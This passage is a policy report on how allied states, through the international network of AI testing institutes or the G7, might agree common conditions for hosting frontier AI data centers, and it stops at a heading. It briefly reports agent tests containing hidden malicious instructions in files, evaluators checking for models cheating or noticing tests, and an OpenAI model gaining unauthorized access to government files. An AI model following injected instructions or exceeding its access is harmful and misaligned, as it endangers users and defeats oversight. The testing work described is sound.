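# Forums where allied states could agree common conditions for hosting frontier AI data centers

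## What host states would have to agree on, and three tests for a forum

A frontier AI data center is a site with enough advanced chips to train or run the most capable AI models. Companies often build or operate such sites outside their home country. The host state is the country where a site stands, regardless of who owns or uses it. It can set hosting conditions, which are requirements for building, powering or operating a site. These can cover how well the operator must guard the site, what the operator must report, and whether officials may inspect it. Each state can write its own conditions, or a group of allied states can agree on a common set, for instance through the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe or the network of national AI safety institutes. As of October 2026, no such forum appears to have adopted a common set.

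Many of the states concerned have few large AI data centers to attach conditions to yet. In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent in the European Union. They list Australia, Italy and South Korea among the US allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. In such countries, hosting conditions would mostly apply to sites not yet built. Operators could meet the conditions more cheaply at these sites, since it is easier to design for a security standard than to retrofit one. But host states would find it harder to insist on the conditions, because developers can still go elsewhere.

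### The parties to a hosted site

Hosting involves at least four parties. One owns the chips, which together with the other IT equipment account for most of the capital cost. A cloud operator runs the building and rents out computing time. An AI developer uses that time to train a model or to run a finished one for customers. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. The host government controls the land and much of what the site needs from outside.

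One company may fill the first three roles, or they may be split among three companies, in which case the host has to address each condition to the right company. The developer knows what a training run is for, while the operator knows who is using the chips and how many, and only the operator can let an inspector into the data center.

The operator's home government is often a fifth party. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil; under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the two principles give jurisdiction to different governments. Among the 775 data center projects outside the United States in its dataset, American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment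 value, and 56 percent by value of the projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and include planned sites, investment stands in for computing capacity, and 36 percent of the value has no identified operator. Still, a host that sets terms for a large AI site will often be dealing with an American company, which may also have orders from the US government.

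### What a host can withhold

Planning permission comes early and lets an authority refuse a site or approve it with conditions. Investment screening, the review of foreign investments on national security grounds, happens at roughly the same stage. According to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI and data center development*, the US government's screening committee, known as CFIUS, and its counterparts in other countries look closely at investments in data centers. But screening may miss a site that a domestic company builds and then rents to a foreign developer.

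A grid connection is probably the most valuable thing a host can offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite queue times, mostly from the International Energy Agency, of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in the United Kingdom. A government that can move a project up the queue has something to bargain with. The UK's AI Growth Zones, which offer faster planning approval and grid connections, are meant to cut the wait by up to five years. Developers can partly avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but most operators treat this as a temporary measure until they get a grid connection.

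An operating licence would last longer than any of these, since the host could review or withdraw it. The United States has no obvious framework or agency for issuing one. According to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), no single regulatory framework governs data centers there, only a growing number of investment, export control, data and supply chain rules. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing the novel risks of these sites. Other hosts may be better placed, but many countries would need new legislation to create a licence specific to AI sites.

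The remaining option is to set conditions by contract. A host can write them into a land lease, a subsidy or a power agreement, but it may also have to accept conditions from the state that supplies the chips. In the Gulf, for example, the United States can tie chips and cloud capacity to governance safeguards, according to War on the Rocks, a national security commentary outlet.

Timing matters for all five levers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one serving it from another continent. Before the company commits that capital, the host is still competing with other states for the investment.

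### Security risks of sites abroad

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data center facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) starts from that attack and sets out four risks of placing frontier sites in other countries:

- Foreign intelligence services, non-state groups or insiders may steal model weights, sabotage the site or gain covert access to it.
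- The host's own law may let its government compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and this holds for close allies too.
- If enough American AI work comes to depend on foreign sites, the hosts gain leverage that they could use in a dispute, and moving out would be expensive.
- Someone may attack the building, as happened in March.

The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, asks which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions "under what conditions". It does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable, and it leaves the likelihood and severity of the threats to later papers. The project is funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of a company with a large stake in the answer. The paper is also written from the American point of view throughout, which matters for any joint text because its second and third risks are reasons for a host to want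 a data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count the power to tax and regulate a site among the benefits of hosting, and suggest that a bloc of hosts could gain leverage similar to that of OPEC members in energy markets.

The host, operator, developer and home government share an interest in preventing theft, since all of them lose if a third country copies the weights. Their interests align poorly on inspection, which protects the host but exposes the home government to risk. Hosting conditions can do fairly little about physical attack. They can require thicker walls, but Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's safety.

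### Acting together or alone

The argument for common terms is that a developer can play one host against another. If one country demands inspections and its neighbour does not, the neighbour gets the site, and the first country gets neither the investment nor the inspections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of the speed of American construction to "jurisdictional arbitrage", the practice of picking friendly states and avoiding difficult ones, and they cite reports of developers turning from Germany to Belgium because the German grid is congested. Governments also compete for developers, as India does by offering foreign data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. Customers can move too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its work across several providers or countries.

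This evidence shows developers moving to escape delay and local opposition, but none of it shows a developer moving to escape a security standard or a reporting duty. A company that already guards its weights well might not bother to move.

The argument against conditions is that they cause delays, which are expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, covering construction, equipment, power, tax and revenue over twelve years. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. A three-month delay reduces that value by $178 million, a six-month delay by $353 million and a one-year delay by $543 million. Doubling electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million. With a one-year delay, the United States falls from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada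 and India.

The modellers call their conclusions tentative and put more trust in the trends than in any single figure. Much of the relevant data is proprietary, and 100 megawatts, though large, is no longer the scale at which companies train frontier models. On these figures, a condition that delayed an American site by three months would cost about 1.8 percent of the site's value. The model puts the UAE about 3.5 percent ahead of the United States before any effect of the war with Iran, so the delay would widen that lead by about half. If every ally imposed the same delay, their positions relative to one another would stay roughly the same, but all would lose ground to the UAE.

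Whether a condition delays a project depends on how the host applies it. A duty to report incidents adds no construction time. A security standard adds little if the developer knows it at the design stage, and perhaps a lot if an inspector must certify the finished building before the power comes on. A host can also use developers' desire to avoid delay by offering a fast lane to projects that accept its terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend such fast lanes, but their criteria concern clean energy, grid upgrades and local economic benefit. On security, they suggest that allies in a coalition of democracies could maintain shared standards for data centers.

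Another objection is that computing sites are becoming the wrong place to regulate. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports an argument that efficient open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make control through a few large cloud providers partly obsolete. This weakens the case for rules based on the amount of computation used, but it applies less to rules for guarding unreleased weights, which are worth stealing however little computation went into them.

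### The test package

Forums are easier to compare if each is given the same request, so this report uses the four hosting conditions below for all of them. The conditions are examples written for this comparison, not a proposal by any government or forum.

- (a) The operator and the developer protect model weights stored at the site to a minimum security standard.
- (b) The developer notifies the host state before it starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations.
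- (c) The operator reports serious incidents to the host state within 72 hours.
- (d) The operator gives the host state's inspectors access to the site and to its records of who used the chips.

All four conditions have counterparts in existing law or published proposals, but each counterpart either falls short of the condition or has a different aim. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI: American state laws and bills, a European code, a set of company commitments and one company's proposal. Eight of the nine include security measures such as the protection of model weights. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers security and nine other subjects. Requiring developers to describe their protections is weaker than requiring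 a minimum level of protection, and states drafting condition (a) would have to decide what that level is. They would also have to specify which attackers the standard is meant to stop, because keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder than keeping out an ordinary criminal.

The figure in condition (b), 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, has the widest support. An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The table compares the three American state laws that use this figure with the European rules, including their provisions on incidents and outside checks.

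| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Deadline for incident reports | Outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
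| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | 10^25 | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

South Korea, a US ally, also uses the 10^26 threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes it as one of several criteria, along with the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The act took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for most fines.

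These laws use the number to define which models or developers they cover. The core duties of the three state laws, as listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), do not include notice before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by contrast, proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier run, inform it about their physical and cyber security, and report large data centers.

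A host could check the size of a run without relying on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the cloud provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The scheme weakens when a developer divides one run among sites in several countries, so that each country's total falls below the threshold. Hosts could close that gap by pooling their counts. No host can do this alone, which makes it a better argument for common terms than the fear of losing investment.

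The threshold will also become outdated. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A forum that adopts the threshold without a procedure for changing it will have to reopen the whole text within a few years.

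The 72-hour deadline in condition (c) matches New York and Illinois. (CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but Davis Wright Tremaine and Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) both give 72 hours.) Agreeing on a deadline looks easy compared with agreeing on what counts as an incident. In the state laws, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* summarizes them, a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to model weights "that results in death or bodily injury". A theft of weights that hurts nobody might therefore go unreported under that heading, even though it is what a state hosting those weights should most want to hear about. The test package counts such a theft as a serious incident.

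Condition (d) departs furthest from current practice. The Illinois audit examines a developer's compliance with the act and does not require the auditor to visit the data center. Inspectors might instead check a cloud provider's customer records, usage logs and system configurations, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. A host cannot verify a compute threshold without this kind of information, so condition (b) depends on condition (d). To keep the work manageable, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first excluding all computing capacity that could not support a large training run, then checking only the rest. Training is easier to inspect than the running of finished models for the public, where, as *Beyond Training* observes, monitoring individual queries intrudes directly on users' privacy.

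California, New York and Illinois apply their laws to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. A state that can regulate models this way still has a reason to set conditions on data centers, because those conditions can apply before a model is deployed. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California's law as focused on deployment, and a company can train a model and have it stolen before deploying it. Governments have been reluctant to regulate data centers for this purpose. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, legislators negotiating the EU AI Act never considered obligations on compute providers.

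### Binding texts, soft law, and who owes what

If states agreed on the package, their agreement could take several legal forms. A treaty is binding, so a state that ratifies it and then ignores it breaks international law. Declarations, codes and recommendations are soft law, meaning agreed texts without legal force. A state that ignores one may be embarrassed and perhaps lose some trust. But soft law is quicker to write, and governments will agree to things in it that they would not accept as legal obligations.

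It also matters whom the text addresses. "Each party shall require operators to report serious incidents" puts a duty on states, and an operator has no duty until its host passes a law or writes the requirement into a permit. "Developers should report serious incidents" is addressed to companies, and a host can sign it without changing its own rules. Whom a text addresses is independent of whether it is binding. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which 20 leading AI companies signed, are soft law for companies, while a summit declaration is soft law for states. Companies are bound by national law, licences and contracts, so the host has to turn whatever a forum agrees into one of those before it binds a data center operator.

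Soft law for companies has a mixed record. A tracker cited by CSIS graded companies on how well they had kept the Seoul commitments, and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. But the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, which suggests that voluntary practice can make binding rules easier to pass. In the EU, the AI Act places broad binding duties on the developers of the largest models, and a voluntary code explains how they can meet them.

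### Three tests for a forum

The first test is mandate, meaning the subjects a forum may deal with and the kinds of decision it may take. Applying it means establishing whether the forum may adopt a text on a given condition and whether that text would bind anyone. A body of scientists may be able to write a security standard for model weights but have no authority to tell a government to impose it. A mandate can also exclude a condition because of its subject matter. Security and inspection, for example, touch on national defence, which governments often keep out of economic and human rights bodies.

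A forum's members are the states that take part in its decisions, not observers or countries that endorse the result later. The membership test is whether they include both the states that compete for the sites and the home states of the companies that run them. American operators account for nearly half of the foreign investment that Richardson and colleagues counted, so a group without the United States leaves out the government that, along with the host's, has legal power over those sites. A group made up only of traditional allies leaves out the UAE, which comes first in the Carnegie model and is therefore the strongest rival bidder.

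Enforcement capacity is a forum's ability to detect when a member breaks a commitment and to impose consequences. A forum has to worry more about host governments than about companies. Dealing with a company that hides a training run is mainly the host's job, but the host itself might promise inspections and then quietly waive them to win a project. The test is whether the other members would find out, and what they could do next. Some forums use peer review, a mild tool in which members examine one another's conduct on a schedule and usually publish a report. Peer review can establish that a country has passed an inspection law, but it would have more trouble establishing that inspections took place, particularly if the host treats the findings as secret.

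## The international network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced AI models and studies what could go wrong with them. Nine countries and the European Union link their institutes, or similar offices, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members employ people who test frontier models, so it is an obvious place to look for help with common hosting conditions.

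### From Seoul to San Diego

The idea for the network came out of the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) contains no specific commitments, but it lists what cooperation might include. Two of the items, monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" and promoting "appropriate research security practices", are relevant to hosting.

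The United States chaired the institutes' first meeting, held in San Francisco in November 2024. Members describe themselves as "technical organisations" in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion (sharing tools and information with countries at all levels of development). All four descriptions contain "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the verbs are "plan" and "hope". The statement has no voting rule, no duty to follow what the group writes, and no complaints procedure for members. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* left governance and the meeting schedule for members to discuss in San Francisco.

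In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and confirmed the new name. The UK also became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### Ten members, and the hosts left out

The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text and were potential members, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. Germany and Italy are therefore represented only through the EU, as are Finland and the Netherlands.

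The Network meets half of the membership test because it includes the United States, the home country of most large foreign operators, but not several of the strongest rival bidders. Of the five countries that come out ahead in the Carnegie model, the United States and Canada have their own seats, Finland is represented through the EU, and the United Arab Emirates and India have no seat. Saudi Arabia is not a member either. Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule* reported that in May 2025 Nvidia announced deals to send hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi firms, while the US government considered a sale on a similar scale to the Emirati company G42.

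Who attends the network's meetings matters as much as which countries belong to it. Members send technical experts, who meet developers, academics and civil society groups there. These experts do not grant planning permission or decide who gets a grid connection, so if they agreed on a hosting condition, each would have to persuade another part of their government to impose it.

### What the joint tests found

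In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run the same tests and compare results, mainly to find out why the results differ. The United States, the UK and Singapore led the first exercise before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, for general academic knowledge, ability to handle several languages and tendency to make things up. According to NIST, the exercise showed that small differences in method can affect the results. A second exercise compared models across languages. Japan AISI, the Japanese institute, announced the reports on the second and third exercises together in July 2025.

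The third exercise, the members' largest by then, covered AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools rather than only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account of it. Nine of the ten members took part; the United States is not listed among them.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes collected tasks from public test sets, Kenya wrote ten more, and the testers built dummy tools so that no agent could do real damage. Other institutes helped translate the material from English into eight languages, with 156 tasks in each. In some tasks the user asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and only an outright refusal counted as a pass. In others the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request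 was vague enough that the agent could go wrong. On average the larger of the two models passed 46 percent of all tasks and the smaller one 23 percent.

People graded every run, and two other models also graded them for comparison. The models' grades differed from the human grades in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the language and the grading model, usually because the model was more lenient.

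The scores deserve little weight. The testers ran each model only once per language, some of the dummy tools did not work properly, and the institutes say they cared more about method than results. An agent may also fail to do harm only because it is incompetent. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks half finished because they could not operate the tools, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

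The UK led the cybersecurity part, in which two openly released models attempted two sets of hacking challenges. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

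The most useful finding for drafting condition (c), the duty to report incidents, is that human graders sometimes disagreed about whether the same run contained any harm. The institutes concluded that testers should agree on how to classify borderline cases before testing starts. Officials deciding what counts as a serious incident at a data center would have the same difficulty.

Members also work in pairs. On 8 and 9 October 2026, the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants. The Japanese side presented its project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. The Korean side described red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) of models that handle images or sound as well as text. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that the official announcement mentions neither a signed agreement nor a plan for joint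 work. The UK and Canada formed a partnership in the same month.

### The 2026 guidance

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul held alongside a machine learning conference. It began the work at workshops in San Diego, where members and industry representatives compared their methods. In February 2026 the Network published five open questions and eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state what they are testing for before they start. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these and gives the UK the job of expanding the points of agreement into what became the July document.

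Disagreement seems to keep a subject out of the common text. The San Diego participants could not agree how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, and the July document has no template. This approach avoids outvoting any member, but it probably also lets a single determined member keep a subject out. Individual institutes covered other open questions in their own posts. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada wrote about what evaluators should disclose, Singapore about testing whole AI systems rather than just models, and France about what to prioritize when money and time are short.

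The result, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), is twenty pages long and covers only automated evaluations of language models, in which software, often another language model, does the grading. Its readers are third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test models for businesses and governments. Much of it builds on a draft by NIST. It advises evaluators to:

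- define what they want to measure and pick existing tests that measure it;
- adjust prompts and settings on one part of the test items (70 to 80 percent, as a starting point) and report results only from a separate part that they have not looked at;
- keep complete logs, including the model version and all settings;
- read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or realized it was in a test.

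The members left out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. They may cover these areas later.

The guidance does not cover data centers, the protection of model weights or site access. Its closest advice on containment is to switch off internet access where a test does not need it and to run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, mainly to stop a model from looking up the answers. Governments had a more pressing reason to care about isolation by September 2026, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

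The Network plans to address agents next, so it may well cover containment more fully. That would still meet only part of a host's needs. A sandbox protects outsiders from the model, but a host must also secure the model against them to meet condition (a).

### Access to the newest models

The institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US institute early access, but these were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's institute also depends on voluntary access, which the US government interrupted in September 2026.

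The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Washington's stated reason was that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle on 25 September, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes a senior official who called it "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6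 Astra before its release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the block. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that access had been restored. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg, carried by NDTV Profit).

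One member of the Network asked companies to shut out the institute of the UK, which coordinates the Network, and the UK regained access by going directly to Washington. The joint exercises could probably have continued anyway, since the first used a model that anyone can download and the cybersecurity tests used openly released ones. A longer block would have done more damage to the British institute's knowledge of the newest models, and the quality of the Network's guidance depends on what its members know.

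Hosts could face the same problem with condition (d), which covers inspection. The US government needed no authority over the British institute because it could approach the American companies directly. It could likewise ask American data center operators to turn away a host's inspectors. A host would have more leverage than the institute had, because it can withhold permits and electricity. But it would be using that leverage as a state rather than through the Network, and the Network's mission statement doesn't oblige the other members to support it.

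### The test package in the Network

Condition (c) fits the Network best. The Seoul text already mentions monitoring incidents, and the members could define a serious incident to include a theft of weights that hurts nobody. They could also draft a common reporting form and list the details that reports should leave out because they would help attackers. They would have to leave the 72-hour deadline to governments, because it is a policy choice. American opposition may be weaker here than on the other conditions, because, as Rozen reports, Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

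The members could also write much of the technical content of (a): which attackers a security standard should stop, what protection that takes, and how to test whether a site provides it. Their mandate for this is weaker, because the Seoul text mentions only security practices in research. However, the US Commerce Secretary has told the American institute to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The institutes would probably need outside help on guards, locks and server hardware, since their joint work so far has been about how models behave.

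For condition (b), the Network could contribute a method for counting operations, including for a training run split among several countries. Requiring notice before the run starts would take a law, and the Network's published tests all concern finished models. Condition (d) is outside the Network's powers because its members have no right to enter a data center, and several can see a new model only if the company agrees.

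Anything the Network wrote on these subjects would be soft law, since members are not obliged to use its texts. The Australian Department of Industry, for example, published the July guidance on a government website as help for evaluators (*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The Network also has no peer review, so members would not learn through it if one of them stopped applying a standard.

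### Whether the new name weakened it

The Network arguably lost something in December 2025, when its mandate changed along with its name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Before the Network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to seek agreement on safety-relevant practices, above all on AI companies' safety frameworks. At that meeting, the members agreed on six qualities for risk assessments, including transparency and reproducibility. Fifteen months later, they listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models" (explanations of how a measured ability could lead to real harm). Their first guidance leaves out the tests most directly concerned with danger.

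One argument for keeping a technical body out of policy is that it will last longer because governments have fewer reasons to leave. The American record gives this some support. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard, yet his administration has stayed in the Network. NIST says that the American institute takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The United States was absent from the July 2025 exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting, and the guidance draws heavily on the American draft. This does not prove that the narrower remit kept the United States in, but the same administration would be unlikely to stay in a group that drafted inspection rules for American data centers.

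The reply looks stronger for hosting conditions, because the 2024 mission statement gave the institutes no power over sites either, so they lost none when the name changed. The change may have made them less likely to take up security or incidents on their own initiative. If so, a government that wants help with (a) or (c) would have to ask. It would do best to ask for a measurement method, such as a test of whether a site can keep out a given class of attacker, because that is what the members now say the Network is for.

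## The G7 and the Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. G7 summits bring together heads of government, whereas the Network brings together technical offices. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers already covers physical security and incident reporting.

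### How the G7 agrees on a text

The G7 has no founding treaty or charter and no permanent secretariat. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., describes a group without formal powers that mainly coordinates policy and exchanges views. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep a sentence out of a joint text. The lack of a charter is also an advantage for agreeing on hosting conditions, because no rule excludes national security or inspection from discussion.

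The G7 presidency passes to another member every January. The presiding government picks the priorities, hosts the meetings, writes the first drafts and decides which outsiders to invite. France invited Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland to the digital ministers' meeting of 29 May 2026, and the French Economy Ministry called this an important innovation of the French presidency. Finance, foreign and digital ministers each have a series of meetings, known as a track, and officials work between meetings.

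The form of a G7 text indicates how much of it the members have agreed to. Every member consents to a leaders' statement or a ministerial declaration, but a chair's statement is the presidency's own account of a discussion, and the other members need not have approved each line.

A G7 project lasts only as long as successive presidencies keep it going, and they have done so with the Hiroshima process. Japan started it at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Digital ministers agreed on an outline of principles for developers that September, and the G7 published the finished code on 30 October. The Italian presidency then negotiated a system for companies to report on how they apply the code. The reporting system opened in February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

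The G7's attitude to AI risk has been less steady. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The leaders recognized risks in only eight of them. By October 2026, G7 ministers were discussing scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

### The eleven actions of the code

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems gives companies voluntary guidance to follow while governments work out more lasting rules. Some of its eleven actions are much more relevant to data centers than others.

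| Action | What developers should do | Bearing on a data center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout development, partly through outside testing | Slight: tests should take place in secure environments |
| 2 | Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release | Partial: developers should keep records of reported incidents |
| 3 | Publish what their systems can do, their limits and their proper uses | None |
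| 4 | Share information and report incidents, including to governments | Direct: condition (c) |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk | Slight: a policy may describe how a site is guarded |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Direct: condition (a) |
| 7 | Help users recognize AI-made content, for instance by watermarking | None |
| 8 | Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks | None |
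| 9 | Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and health | None |
| 10 | Help to write and adopt international technical standards | Indirect: a possible source of a security standard |
| 11 | Manage training data and protect personal data and intellectual property | Slight: some of the data sits on the site's servers |

Action 6 is the code's closest equivalent to a hosting condition. Under it, developers should store model weights in a secure environment with limited access, control who can reach the servers, run a program to detect insider threats, and review these measures regularly. Protection should be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which in practice leaves the developer to judge how much is enough.

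The code leaves out the host state and, when it is a different company from the developer, the data center's operator. A developer that rents chips in someone else's building can promise to protect its weights, but the operator controls entry to the building and employs the guards. The code gives states nothing to do beyond reminding them of their human rights obligations.

### What each hosting condition would add

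Condition (a), minimum protection for model weights, needs the least new text. The G7 would have to extend action 6 to operators and replace "appropriate" with a stated level. Ministers could leave the technical detail to the Network or a standards body and refer to the result. The G7 has published a similar minimum list for AI "software bills of materials", which record the components in a piece of software.

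Incident reporting needs more work, even though two actions mention it. Action 2 covers systems already on the market, so it excludes the theft of an unreleased model. Under action 4, developers share information with public authorities where appropriate and with care for intellectual property, and a company embarrassed by a theft could cite either qualification to avoid reporting it. To meet condition (c), the text would need to require operators to report serious incidents, defined to include such a theft, to the host state within 72 hours.

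None of the code's eleven actions requires developers to notify a government before a training run, so condition (b) would be a twelfth. Developers already have the information, because they assess risks during development under action 1 and know roughly how large a run will be before they start it. The new action would contain the threshold of 10^26 operations and a rule for adding up a run split among several countries. It should also set a date for reviewing the threshold. The G7 treats the code as a living document, and its digital ministers meet at least once a year, so they could keep the threshold in an annex and revise it there.

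Condition (d), on inspections, has no counterpart in the code either. Under action 1, developers arrange independent testing of their models. Inspectors would examine a data center and its customer records, both of which belong to an operator that the code does not address. The G7 would have to write this condition from scratch, including rules on what inspectors may copy and whom they may tell. American negotiators would probably care most about those rules.

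Even a rewritten code would address only companies, so the G7 members would also need a declaration in which each government says it will require these conditions of sites on its territory.

The G7 did something similar in 2026 on the safety of children online. On 29 May its digital ministers backed seven common principles, including age checks, safety by design and parental controls. At the summit in Évian, France, 19 days later, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) urged governments and digital service providers to act. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call. Like hosting conditions, these are common demands on companies that are often based in another country.

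A hosting declaration modelled on that text would probably share its limits. The text is a call to act, and its provision on technical measures applies "according to respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". If a hosting declaration contained the same phrase, a government could agree to inspections and then never pass an inspection law. Protecting children is also a more popular cause than inspecting server halls, and G7 members don't compete for investment by weakening child protection.

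### Bringing in states outside the seven

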